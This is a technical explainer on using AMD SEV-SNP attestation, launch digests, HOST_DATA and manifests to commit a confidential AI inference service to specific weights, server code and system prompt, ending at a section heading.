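# Committing to an AI workload at launch on AMD SEV-SNP: HOST_DATA and the launch digest

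## What does a launch-time commitment prove, and to whom?

AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is a security feature of AMD's server processors, available since the third EPYC generation of 2021. It prevents the owner of a computer from reading the memory of a virtual machine running there, and the processor signs reports on how the virtual machine started. A launch-time commitment uses those reports to tie a running service to particular files. At launch, a short fingerprint of the files is recorded in a field that every later report on that virtual machine contains.

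Suppose a law firm wants an AI agent to read its clients' contracts. A small company operates the agent. It has put an openly published model behind a model server, written a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before every request) and rented the hardware from a cloud provider. The firm sees only an internet address and plausible answers. It cannot tell whether the weights are the advertised ones or a cheaper, more heavily compressed version, whether the server keeps a copy of each contract, or whether the prompt contains an instruction the operator would want to hide. The operator's terms of service may rule all of this out, but the firm would like evidence it can check.

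Providers have begun to offer such checks, largely because customers with sensitive data ask for them. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* mentions financial records, health data and proprietary research. On 25 November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot of Private Inference, which processes prompts on isolated, attested hardware that OpenAI cannot inspect, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. The product is in alpha and has no public price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). A year earlier, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs had set out design principles for such systems in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Model owners also have a motive, since an administrator could copy a model that a laboratory runs on a remote server, as Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) points out. Specialist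 hosts, including Phala, Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Privatemode, already sell attested inference, but the market is still tiny. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, estimates that they handle no more than 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Phala and some others use TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, to which the same reasoning applies, although its reports have different fields.

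### Who has to trust whom

The law firm is the client. The company that built the agent is the service operator. The cloud provider is the host, including its staff, operating system and hypervisor (the program that creates and schedules virtual machines). AMD made the processor. The verifier checks the signed report and may be a program on the firm's own computers or an outside auditor.

SEV-SNP treats the host as an adversary. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) says a cloud provider might run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices, misconfigure the platform, or start the virtual machine from an altered image. The client still relies on the provider to keep the machine running, which the hardware cannot enforce. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), adds that the client depends on whoever has physical possession of the server not to tap the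 memory bus or glitch the chip's voltage. That is usually the same cloud company, so the client must trust it with physical security while distrusting the hypervisor it runs. This still narrows what can go wrong, because a rogue administrator would need physical access to the server, not just a remote login, to have a chance of succeeding.

Everyone involved has to trust AMD. The client and the operator both assume that the silicon has no backdoor, that AMD keeps its root keys secret, and that nobody can exploit the secure processor's firmware. The last assumption has already failed once. Asad and colleagues describe a software-only attack on the first generation of SEV-SNP chips that extracted the secret from which the signing keys are derived. That secret was enough to forge attestation reports for the affected chips.

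Whether the firm must also trust the operator depends on how much the firm, or an auditor it trusts, can inspect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make auditing of the workload an optional requirement for protecting user data. They are clear that without an audit the data may still be safe, but the data owner has to take the model owner's word for it. A commitment to the weights, the server code and the prompt can reduce that dependence. The operator still chooses the files but can no longer swap them unnoticed, provided that the machine really uses the committed files. Much of what follows is about that condition.

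The operator can also use the report to protect proprietary weights. It can store them encrypted and release the key only to a virtual machine whose report shows the software it authorised. The same signed report can therefore help the operator decide whether to provide the weights to the machine and the client decide whether to send it the contracts.

### From a file to a signature

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for SHA-256 and 48 for SHA-384. The same file always gives the same string, changing one byte gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Publishing a file's hash is therefore a cryptographic commitment, because the publisher can't later pass off a different file as the original. If the operator publishes the hash of its system prompt on Monday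 and shows the firm a prompt on Friday, the firm can hash that prompt and check whether it matches the published hash. To commit to many files at once, the operator lists their hashes in one document, called a manifest, and hashes the manifest. The commitment doesn't show whether any computer has ever loaded the files.

For that link the firm needs the hardware. A confidential virtual machine, or guest, runs like any other virtual machine except that the processor's memory controller encrypts everything the guest writes to memory, under a key that the hypervisor never holds. When the guest pauses, the hardware encrypts its register contents too. It also catches attempts to feed the guest stale or rearranged memory. The hypervisor still decides when the guest runs and can stop it at any time. (AI models mostly run on separate accelerators, to which none of this extends by itself. Pattern Labs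 and Anthropic describe accelerators with isolation and attestation of their own, and ways of attaching an ordinary one to the protected part of the processor.)

The secure processor, a small ARM core on the same chip, holds the keys. It runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores. To launch a guest, the hypervisor must give the secure processor the guest's initial memory page by page. The secure processor encrypts each page and adds it to a running hash. The final value of that hash is the launch digest. Whenever the guest later requests an attestation report, the secure processor issues about a kilobyte of data containing the launch digest, the guest's security settings, the firmware versions and a signature.

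The signature is worth something because of the chain behind it. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for a key that belongs to one physical chip, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key or VCEK. That key signs the report. The secure processor derives it from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture, mixed with the version numbers of the firmware, so a chip with different firmware signs with a different key. A verifier who holds a known-good copy of AMD's root key can follow the chain down and conclude that a genuine AMD processor, with firmware of a stated version, produced this report. (Cloud providers that prefer not to reveal which chip a customer is on can sign with an alternative key that AMD issues to them.)

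Powell says that attestation "delays and delegates" the decision to trust. The host can launch whatever it likes, but the firm waits for the report and sends its contracts only if the values in it match the ones it expected.

### The fields that can hold a hash

Three fields of the attestation report can hold a hash that someone chose or caused to be computed. The sizes and rules below come from AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), which defines the secure processor's commands.

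| Field | Size | Who sets it | When | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | 48 bytes | The secure processor, which computes it from what the host loads | During launch | No |
| HOST_DATA | 32 bytes | The host | At the end of launch | No |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes | The guest | With each request for a report | Yes, from one report to the next |

The secure processor rejects launch commands for a guest once it is running, so any hash in MEASUREMENT or HOST_DATA must be put there before the guest executes its first instruction. SEV-SNP has no other register in which the guest could accumulate hashes later.

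Both values stay with the guest for its lifetime, even if the host moves it to another server using AMD's migration procedure. HOST_DATA is exactly the size of a SHA-256 hash, so it is well suited to holding the hash of a manifest. MEASUREMENT has no space for arbitrary data, so an operator who wants it to reflect a manifest has to include the manifest, or its hash, in what the secure processor measures.

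A hash in REPORT_DATA is only as trustworthy as the guest software that put it there, even though the field looks like the easiest choice and Asad and colleagues list a manifest hash among its uses. That software picks the value when it requests a report. An intruder who took over the guest an hour ago and can request reports can therefore get a new one containing any hash, with a valid AMD signature.

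REPORT_DATA can also tie the report to a connection, which the launch fields can't do. Without that tie, a host running an unaltered guest and a doctored one could show the firm a genuine report from the first and route the firm's traffic to the second. To prevent this, the guest generates a key pair for its encrypted connections and puts the hash of the public key in REPORT_DATA. The firm then checks that its connection uses that key, and so ends inside the guest that the report describes. The guest also includes a random number from the firm in the hash, which shows that the report is fresh. Newer firmware lets the host request a report on a guest without the guest's help, but the firmware then fills REPORT_DATA with zeros. Such a report still shows what was fixed at launch, but it isn't tied to any connection.

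### Recorded, loaded, well behaved

People who say a service has "attested weights" may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that somebody recorded a hash. Suppose the firm receives a valid report whose HOST_DATA equals the hash of the operator's manifest. AMD's signature establishes that the host supplied those 32 bytes when it launched this guest, but it establishes nothing about the files. The report would still be genuine and the hash would still match if the host had copied the hash from the operator's website, supplied it at launch, and started a guest containing a different model and prompt.

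Showing that the guest loaded the named files takes more evidence. The secure processor hashes the guest's initial memory as it loads it, so a matching launch digest means that those bytes were in the guest when it started. In a typical launch they include the boot firmware, the Linux kernel, the small initial file system and the kernel's command line. A weights file of several hundred gigabytes arrives from a disk or over the network after the guest has booted, and Asad and colleagues note that the digest covers nothing that arrives that late. The firm therefore has to infer in three steps that the guest loaded the right weights. First, the digest identifies the startup code. Second, somebody has examined that code and found that it hashes the weights, compares the result with the manifest and refuses to serve if they differ. Third, the service is answering, so the comparison must have succeeded.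 Each step can fail, and the second requires a person or a program to examine the code, which no signature can replace. Who should make the comparison when the hash is in HOST_DATA is a separate design question.

The measurement does not show that the files behave well. Asad and colleagues call it "identity, not behavior". If the operator builds a backdoor into its server, the secure processor will measure the backdoored image correctly and sign the result. With closed-source software, the firm learns only that a particular binary is running, and perhaps that it is the same binary as last week. With model weights, the firm learns even less about behavior, because reading billions of numbers does not reveal what a model will do when a contract contains a hidden instruction.

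Identifying the software and weights is still useful because it lets the firm use evidence from elsewhere. If an auditor has reviewed the server software, or a testing institute has evaluated the weights, the firm can use matching hashes to connect that work to the machine now processing its contracts. Without the hashes, the firm can't tell whether the audit and evaluation covered the software and model on that machine.

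The value of the connection depends on the audit. In November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code in the systems of NEAR AI, one of the specialist hosts, in a case Miller reconstructs in detail. NEAR AI's model server, a widely used open-source program called SGLang, ran inside the protected machine. One of its administrative routes, meant for updating weights, could run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had never set the password for these routes, and a bug in its own proxy let an outside request reach them. The configuration was public. Since July, a company called teemoon had been reviewing every image NEAR AI released, and by August it had noted that the routes required no password. It missed the flaw in the proxy and the fact that one of the routes could execute code. The reviewers had correctly identified the software and read a good part of it, but this did not prevent the attack.

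## What should a manifest of an AI workload contain?

The manifest should cover everything that shapes the agent's answers but reaches the guest after boot, because the launch digest does not cover it. For the law firm's contract agent, the operator might publish the manifest below. The base model has 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, so its weights total 140 GB. Each hash is truncated at "…"; a full hash has 64 hexadecimal digits.

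```json
{
  "format": "contract-agent/1",
  "weights": {
    "source": "example-lab/base-70b, revision 4c1e…",
    "verity_root_hash": "7be0…",
    "verity_salt": "51aa…",
    "data_blocks": 34179688
  },
  "tokenizer": { "sha256": "c3d9…" },
  "adapters": [ { "name": "leases", "sha256": "08f7…" } ],
  "server_image": { "digest": "sha256:e2b4…" },
  "server_flags": [ "--dtype", "bfloat16",
                    "--max-model-len", "32768", "--enable-lora" ],
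  "system_prompt": { "salted_sha256": "a91c…" },
  "tools": { "sha256": "5d60…" },
  "gpu": { "count": 1, "architecture": "blackwell",
           "confidential_mode": true }
}
```

The tokenizer is the table the server uses to split text into the units the model processes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts the base model to one task, in this case leases. The server image is a container image, a packaged file system that holds the model server and the operator's own agent program. The agent program puts the system prompt in front of each request and runs the tools the model calls, such as a search in the firm's clause library. The tool definitions are the names, descriptions and parameters given to the model. Commercial configurations are similar. For example, the sample in Tinfoil's *Model weights* also pins a model revision, a root hash, an image digest and the server's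 flags.

### Which program enforces each entry

A program in the guest must check each hash. In the example, a small startup program called the launcher does most of the checking. It is part of the guest's initial file system, so the launch digest covers it, and it starts the model server only after its checks succeed.

| Entry | Suitable value | What enforces it in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | dm-verity root hash | The Linux kernel, on every read from disk |
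| Tokenizer | SHA-256 of the file | The launcher, which copies the file into memory and then hashes the copy |
| Adapters | SHA-256 of each file | The launcher, in the same way |
| Server image | Image digest | The container runtime, as it downloads the image |
| Server flags | The flags themselves | The launcher, which starts the server with these flags and no others |
| System prompt | Salted SHA-256 | The launcher checks the file, and the agent program uses only that file |
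| Tool definitions | SHA-256 of the file | The launcher and the agent program, as for the prompt |
| GPU requirements | A list of conditions | The launcher, with NVIDIA's attestation tool |

The service also has to use the same bytes that passed the check. For instance, an image digest is the hash of a short document that lists the hash of every layer, and the container runtime compares each layer with its hash when the layer arrives. The runtime does not repeat this check later, so it has to unpack the image somewhere the host cannot alter it, such as a RAM disk in the guest's encrypted memory. Tinfoil uses such a RAM disk by default for temporary data.

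The manifest can list flags as text instead of hashing them, because they are short and a reader learns more from the text. Flags deserve as much attention as the weights, because a flag can make the server compress the weights as it loads them. The server would then read the genuine files and every hash would match, but the law firm would still get the cheaper model it was worried about. The password that NEAR AI never set was also a missing setting in software that was otherwise correctly identified. Many servers also take settings from environment variables, so the launcher should start the server with a clean environment or the manifest should list the variables too.

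The manifest can only state conditions that the GPU must meet. The GPU signs its own evidence about its firmware and mode, and a program in the guest has to check that evidence. Tinfoil's boot process checks every GPU's evidence and aborts if a check fails. A client who recognises the launch digest can therefore infer that the GPUs passed, without handling any GPU evidence.

Nothing enforces one line in the example, the "source" field, which gives the model's name and revision. The launcher never looks them up, so the guest would start even if the field were wrong. The field still helps an outsider, who can download that revision, compute the root hash and compare. An operator could also add a line such as "data_retention": "none", but no program in the guest could check it, so it would only repeat the promise in the terms of service. An auditor might confirm it by reading the server's code,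 but the evidence would then come from the image digest and the audit, not the line. Tools that run on outside servers have a similar limit, since the hash fixes what the model reads about the clause search but not what the search server does with a query.

Longer manifests tend to include such lines. The *Agent Manifest SDK*, an early Python package, binds ten kinds of artifact, including the documents an agent searches, its memory, its log of decisions and records of human approval. Its sample entry for a model that another company serves over the internet contains only a provider, a model name and a version string. The guest cannot check that string against the weights on the company's servers. The log of decisions grows while the agent works, so a value fixed at launch cannot cover it. These entries may well be useful to an auditor, but committing to them at launch does not make them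 more reliable.

### Weights: a hash tree in place of one long hash

A manifest can commit to 140 GB of weights by including the SHA-256 hash of the file. At startup, the launcher would hash the whole file and compare the result with the manifest. A single processor core hashes roughly two gigabytes a second, so this would take a little over a minute, which is tolerable.

After the launcher checks the file, the model server has to read it again from a disk that the host controls, so the host can deliver the genuine bytes to the launcher and different bytes to the server. Tinfoil (2026) points out in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* that a signature on the file has the same weakness if the guest checks it once and then goes back to the disk. The launcher could prevent this by copying the file into encrypted memory and hashing the copy. That works well for a tokenizer or an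 adapter, but base models are often too big. In Tinfoil's sample configuration, the weights take up 62.6 GB and the guest has 64 GiB (68.7 GB) of memory, so a full copy would leave the server about 6 GB to work in.

dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel, checks each piece of a disk at the moment a program reads it. Android phones have relied on it since 2013 to detect changes to their system partition. It needs some preparation, which the operator does once, before any guest starts:

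1. The operator packs the weight files into a read-only disk image and divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes.
2. A tool called veritysetup puts a fixed value, the salt, in front of each block and hashes the two together with SHA-256. Each block yields a 32-byte hash.
3. The tool packs these hashes into blocks of 4,096 bytes as well. One such hash block holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes.
4. It hashes the hash blocks in the same way, packs the results into further hash blocks, and continues until a single block remains.
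5. The hash of that last block, again with the salt, is the root hash, which goes into the manifest.

In the example, 140 × 10⁹ / 4,096 rounds up to 34,179,688 data blocks, and repeatedly dividing by 128 gives the number of blocks in each higher level.

| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Next level | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
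| Next level | 17 | 70 kB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 kB |

The tree therefore has four levels of hash blocks, which total about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the weights. Tinfoil measured the same proportion on real models. The tree is shallow because each block holds 128 hashes. A tree that combined hashes in pairs would need 26 levels for the same data.

When the model server reads part of the file, the kernel fetches the data block from the host's disk, hashes it and compares the result with the value in the hash block above. That hash block also came from the host's disk, so the kernel checks it against the level above in the same way, and so on up to the root hash. The first read therefore takes five hash computations, one for the data block and one for each level. Later reads take fewer because the kernel keeps verified hash blocks in memory, and the upper three levels together take up less than 9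 MB. If any comparison fails, the server gets a read error instead of the block. The check is transparent to the server, which needs no changes.

Over a complete load, the kernel hashes about 141 GB, hardly more than the launcher would have hashed with plain SHA-256, but no second, unchecked read follows. Tinfoil found that loading from a fast disk with nothing cached took about 80% longer with verification than without. The weights usually load once per server start, and dm-verity plays no part in serving requests after they reach GPU memory. Tinfoil took about four minutes to prepare the image for a 183 GB model and thirteen minutes for a 554 GB model.

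All of this depends on the root hash. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page says the root hash "should be trusted as there is no other authenticity beyond this point". If the host can choose the root hash, it can build a valid tree over any weights.

The launcher must also set the verification options itself and not take them from the host, because two of them weaken the protection even when the root hash in the manifest is correct. With ignore_corruption, the kernel logs a bad block and delivers it anyway. With check_at_most_once, it verifies each data block only on the first read, and the documentation says that this misses tampering while the system runs, which a hostile host can do. The launcher also must not take the salt and block sizes from the header that veritysetup writes to the disk. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the tool that builds its weight volumes, ignores that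 header. It fixes the algorithm and block sizes in code and derives the salt from the model's name and revision.

A root hash is also harder to reproduce than a plain file hash because it covers a disk image. The same weight files produce a different image if another version of the packing software orders them differently or writes different timestamps. An auditor therefore needs the exact packing procedure to derive the root hash from the published weights. To make packing reproducible, Tinfoil uses numbered, frozen specifications of the file layout and packs the files in a container with pinned tool versions.

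### Equivalent manifests with different hashes

The operator also has to hash the manifest itself, and a hash function works on bytes, not on meaning. These two lines describe the same GPU requirement:

```
{"count":1,"confidential":true}
{ "confidential": true, "count": 1 }
```

Two manifests can contain the same JSON data and still have different hashes, because the hash depends on the exact bytes of the file. For example, the SHA-256 hash of an empty JSON object, `{}`, begins with 44136fa3. If a text editor adds a line break at the end, the hash begins with ca3d163b. An operator who reformats the manifest between publishing it and launching the guest will therefore get a mismatch that looks just like an attack.

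Key order and whitespace are the usual reasons the same manifest produces different bytes, but JSON also allows several spellings of a number (1, 1.0, 1e0) and of a letter ("é" can also appear as an escape code). One remedy is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which the RFC Editor's *RFC 8785* describes. It removes optional whitespace, sorts the keys and prescribes one way to write each number and string. In that form the example manifest begins with "adapters" and fits on one line. The *Agent Manifest SDK* uses this scheme.

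Canonicalization still allows "é" to be encoded in Unicode as either one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and the two encodings produce different hashes. It also does not apply to the separate files that the manifest refers to. The system prompt, for example, is plain text, so adding a trailing line break or switching to Windows-style line endings will change its hash.

It is safer to canonicalize the manifest once, when the operator writes it, and treat the result as fixed bytes from then on. The launcher hashes the bytes it received and parses them only if the hash matches. If it parsed and rewrote the manifest before hashing, a parser bug could let an altered manifest through or let the host attack the launcher with a malformed one. Canonical form isn't strictly necessary when the bytes are fixed, and Tinfoil hashes its configuration file as it stands in a public repository.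 Canonical form helps when several programs generate or exchange manifests and must independently produce the same bytes.

Two parsers can interpret the same manifest differently, even though its hash matches for both. If the key "server_image" appears twice, some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so an auditor's tool might display one image while the launcher starts another. The canonicalization standard only accepts a stricter form of JSON that forbids duplicate keys, and the launcher should also reject any manifest that contains them.

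### A bare hash does not hide a short prompt

An operator may want to commit to its system prompt without publishing it. If the public manifest contains a plain SHA-256 hash of the prompt, anyone can test guesses by hashing them and comparing the results with the published hash, even though nobody can invert the function.

Suppose a competitor has pieced together most of the contract agent's prompt, perhaps from a former employee. It still doesn't know the highest liability cap the agent should accept (a whole percentage from 1 to 200) or which of 1,000 insurers the agent should recommend, which leaves 200,000 possible prompts. A laptop can hash all of them in about a second, and the one whose hash matches the manifest is the real prompt. A short stock prompt is even easier to find, because it will be on a list of common prompts.

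A random salt prevents this. The operator draws 32 random bytes *s*, puts them in front of the prompt *p*, and publishes

*c* = SHA-256(*s* ‖ *p*),

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. To test a guess at the prompt, the competitor would now also have to guess *s*, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The salted hash binds the operator to the prompt as firmly as a plain one. When an auditor asks to see the prompt, the operator hands over *s* and *p*, and the auditor recomputes *c*. The salt should have a fixed length, so that nobody can argue later about where it ends and the prompt begins.

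The salt must stay out of the public manifest, but the guest needs it for the comparison, so the operator has to deliver both the salt and the prompt to the guest in encrypted form. If they were stored unencrypted on the host's disk, the salt would not keep the prompt secret from the host. A salt also doesn't stop the model from repeating its instructions to a user who asks cleverly, but without the salt, that user can't use the manifest to check whether the text is the actual prompt.

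Operators also have to decide whether to draw a new salt for each release. If operators keep the same salt, clients can see whether the prompt has changed between releases, which the law firm would probably like to know. But an auditor who received the salt once could then test guesses about every later version of the prompt. If operators draw a new salt each time, the hash always changes, so clients cannot tell whether the prompt has changed.

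Weights hardly need a salt for secrecy, because nobody can guess 140 GB of private numbers. But if a supposedly private model is really a published one, anyone can find out by hashing published models and comparing the results. The dm-verity salt would not prevent this because it is public, and in Tinfoil's format anyone who knows the model's name and revision can compute it.

### Weights that stay encrypted until the guest passes a check

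dm-verity detects altered weights, but the host can still copy them. For an openly published base model this hardly matters. The lease adapter, which the operator may have trained on confidential contracts, is a different case, and so are the weights of a commercial laboratory.

NVIDIA advises such owners to keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the confidential virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the weights can be stored as encrypted files in the guest's disk image, on encrypted storage, or on a server from which the guest downloads them after boot. The model's owner builds the guest image with remote login off and includes little beyond the inference server, the startup logic, an attestation client and the GPU libraries. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how the guest gets the key. The guest sends the verifier evidence from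 the processor and the GPU, tied to a fresh random number from the verifier. A key broker, a server that holds the decryption keys, sends the model key over a secure channel only after the verifier has checked the evidence against the approved values. In the Kubernetes edition of that document, the evidence also covers the policy that governs the containers.

Encrypting the weights moves enforcement out of the guest. In the example manifest, the launcher does not start if a hash is wrong, but a host could replace the launcher, and the change would go unnoticed if no client checked the launch digest. With encrypted weights, the host gains nothing by replacing the launcher, because the altered guest gets no key and has no model to serve.

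The law firm benefits less from encryption than the owner does. The broker checks the guest, but the owner can encrypt any weights it likes, including a more heavily compressed version. A released key shows that the guest satisfied the owner, and the firm still needs the root hash to learn which weights are running. The hash tree is also still needed to protect against the host, because common disk encryption has no integrity check. A host that changes the encrypted data will garble part of the weights without causing an error. Tinfoil's format for private models uses both methods. The hash tree covers the unencrypted image, and the image and tree are then encrypted together. The format also derives each decryption key from a master key and the root hash, so the key for one set of weights cannot decrypt another.

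In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a standard for this kind of key release, the Weight Custody Manifest. (Anthropic has since bought the company, as Kovacs (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*.) The manifest sets the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt a model builder's weights, so its purpose differs from that of the contract agent's manifest, despite the name. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the need for it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*: a company wants to run an agent on its own machines, next to its internal records, while the model's provider wants only an approved serving application to use the weights.

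*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a workload obtains a model key. The workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. Its attestation evidence binds that challenge to a measurement of the running software and a transport key specific to this launch. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the model key so that only this workload can decrypt it. The builder can withdraw access later. The steps are close to NVIDIA's. The main addition is a format for the key-release conditions that different vendors' brokers and servers could share.

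The release consists of a preview specification, a Python development kit and a suite of 91 tests. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two public clouds. The public demonstration is a much weaker test because it runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite also uses synthetic root certificates, and it skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Passing all 91 tests therefore shows that the code follows the protocol, but a builder has to repeat the exchange on a particular server to find out whether that server would protect the weights.

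An attacker who can forge attestation reports, as became possible on the first SEV-SNP chips, will also get the model key from the broker. Pogorelec calls this gap sharp, and even a successful run on real hardware does not close it. The builder can refuse further requests after discovering the theft, but the attacker keeps whatever it has already decrypted.

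## How can the launch digest cover the manifest?

The launcher in the contract agent's guest checks each file against the manifest, but the manifest comes from a disk that the host controls. The launcher therefore needs a hash of the manifest that the host can't change unnoticed. The operator can include this hash in the bytes that the secure processor measures at launch. A guest started with a different manifest hash then has a different launch digest, which the law firm will see in the signed report.

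### Three commands and one formula

The hypervisor launches a guest by sending the secure processor three kinds of command, which AMD defines in its firmware specification:

1. SNP_LAUNCH_START begins the launch. The hypervisor passes the guest policy, a set of restrictions that stay with the guest for life, such as whether the host may use debugging commands on it. The secure processor checks that the machine satisfies the policy and sets the launch digest to zero.
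2. SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE adds memory, and the hypervisor repeats it until the initial memory is complete. For each page, the secure processor updates the digest and encrypts the page with the guest's key.
3. SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH ends the launch. The hypervisor passes HOST_DATA and, optionally, a signed ID block. The secure processor then fixes the digest and allows the guest to run.

The digest does not cover the policy. A host could load the right pages under a policy that permits debugging and then decrypt the guest's memory with a debugging command, and the digest would still be correct. The attestation report has a separate field for the policy, so the firm has to check both that field and the digest.

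The digest starts as 48 zero bytes. For every 4 KB page, the secure processor fills in a structure called PAGE_INFO and hashes it, and the result replaces the old digest:

DIGEST_NEW = SHA-384(PAGE_INFO)

The structure is 112 bytes long.

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| DIGEST_CUR | 48 | The digest so far |
| CONTENTS | 48 | The SHA-384 hash of the page, or zeros for some page types |
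| LENGTH | 2 | The length of the structure |
| PAGE_TYPE | 1 | The page type that the hypervisor chose |
| IMI_PAGE | 1 | A flag for pages that help to migrate a guest |
| VMPL permissions | 4 | What software at privilege levels 1, 2 and 3 may do with the page |
| GPA | 8 | The page's address in the guest's memory |

(A guest can divide its software among four privilege levels, of which level 0 is the highest. A diagram by Asad and colleagues lists permissions for all four, but in AMD's structure the byte for level 0 is always zero. Anyone writing a program to compute the digest should follow AMD.)

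A toy guest with three pages illustrates the formula. Let h(X) be the SHA-384 hash of page X, and let U(d, c, a) be the hash of a PAGE_INFO structure with current digest d, contents c and address a. The structure's other fields stay the same throughout the example.

```
Launch 1: A at 0x1000, then B at 0x2000, then C at 0x3000
  d1 = U(0,  h(A), 0x1000)
  d2 = U(d1, h(B), 0x2000)
  d3 = U(d2, h(C), 0x3000)

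Launch 2: the same addresses, but C before B
  d1 = U(0,  h(A), 0x1000)
  e2 = U(d1, h(C), 0x3000)
  e3 = U(e2, h(B), 0x2000)

Launch 3: the original order, but B and C trade addresses
  d1 = U(0,  h(A), 0x1000)
  f2 = U(d1, h(B), 0x3000)
  f3 = U(f2, h(C), 0x2000)
```

The final digests d3, e3 and f3 all differ. Launch 3 shows why the digest has to include each page's address. Suppose B holds code that checks the manifest, C holds code that starts the model server, and A always jumps to address 0x2000. If the host swapped the addresses of B and C, A would jump straight to the code that starts the model server and skip the check, even though the host had loaded the same three pages in the same order.

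The guest's memory is exactly the same after launch 2 as after launch 1, so the change of order does no harm. The digest differs only because each step includes the result of the previous one. Anyone who wants to predict the digest therefore needs to know both the pages and the order in which the hypervisor loads them.

### Pages whose contents the digest leaves out

The secure processor doesn't hash the contents of every page. It depends on the page type:

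| Page type | CONTENTS field | What the page holds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hash of the page | Code and data, such as the boot firmware |
| VMSA | Hash of the page, with two clock settings counted as zero | The starting registers of one virtual processor |
| Zero | Zeros | Zeros, which the secure processor writes itself |
| Unmeasured | Zeros | Whatever the host put there |
| Secrets | Zeros | Keys for the guest's messages to the secure processor |
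| CPUID | Zeros | A list of processor features, supplied by the host |

The address and type of every page still enter the digest. The host can't relabel a normal page as unmeasured to keep its contents out of the hash, because that would change the PAGE_TYPE field and therefore the digest.

Zero pages and unmeasured pages look the same in the CONTENTS column, but only zero pages have known contents. The secure processor fills a zero page with zeros, whatever the host left in it. It encrypts an unmeasured page as is, so the host can change the contents without changing the digest. Putting the manifest's hash in an unmeasured page therefore wouldn't commit the operator to that manifest.

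Leaving out the secrets page keeps the digest predictable, because the secure processor generates the page's keys at random for each launch. The contents of the CPUID page are not hashed either, according to AMD's specification. Asad and colleagues say the same in one passage but call the page part of the launch measurement in another. Instead of hashing the contents, the secure processor checks the host's values for standard processor features and rejects those that would make the guest insecure. If the host tried to avoid this check by supplying the values in an ordinary page, the measurement would change, according to *sev guest* in the Linux documentation. Because the CPUID page's contents are not hashed, two guests with the same digest can see somewhat different processor features.

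### How the kernel gets into the digest

In an ordinary launch, the hypervisor loads only the boot firmware and the starting registers this way. The usual open-source firmware is OVMF, which prepares the virtual machine and then starts the operating system. *SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024), which presents a set of open-source tools for starting and attesting SEV-SNP guests, explains that the digest normally covers only this firmware and the registers. The operator's launcher is in the guest's initial file system (the initial RAM disk), so the digest normally doesn't cover it.

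QEMU, the program that runs virtual machines on many Linux hosts, can hand the firmware a kernel, an initial RAM disk and a kernel command line (a line of text with settings for the kernel). But QEMU belongs to the untrusted host. For that reason OVMF at first refused to take these items from QEMU in an encrypted guest. Murik (2021), in *Measured SEV boot with kernel/initrd/cmdline*, pointed out that often they aren't secret and only need protection against changes. The guest can therefore accept them from the host if it checks them first. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, calls this method measured direct boot. It works as follows:

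1. Before the launch, QEMU computes the SHA-256 hashes of the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the command line, and writes them into a table in a page that the firmware reserves for this purpose.
2. The hypervisor loads the firmware, including the table, so the three hashes enter the launch digest.
3. The guest starts. The firmware fetches the three items from QEMU, hashes each one and compares it with the table. If any hash differs, the firmware refuses to boot.

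Singh's source code, *QEMU SEV support*, defines the table as three 32-byte hashes with some identifiers and lengths, totaling 168 bytes, padded to 176.

The untrusted host can safely fill in the table. If it enters the hash of a doctored kernel, the launch digest changes. If it enters the right hash but supplies the doctored kernel, the firmware stops the boot. If it loads firmware that skips the comparison, the launch digest changes because the secure processor hashes the firmware too.

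QEMU fills in the table only if the operator turns on a setting called kernel-hashes, and Murik's patch introducing the setting leaves it off by default. The firmware also has to support the table. Wilke and Scopelliti had to build a special variant of OVMF, because the build script in AMD's repository produces one without this support. An operator who misses either step can still get a working guest and a validly signed report, but the report's digest won't cover the launcher.

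SNPGuard extends the method to the rest of the operating system. It adds one line of text to the kernel command line, containing the dm-verity root hash of the guest's main file system, so the launch digest covers that file system too. The file system is then read-only, but Linux needs to write to some directories, so SNPGuard copies these into the guest's encrypted memory during startup.

### Why the weights stay out of the launch

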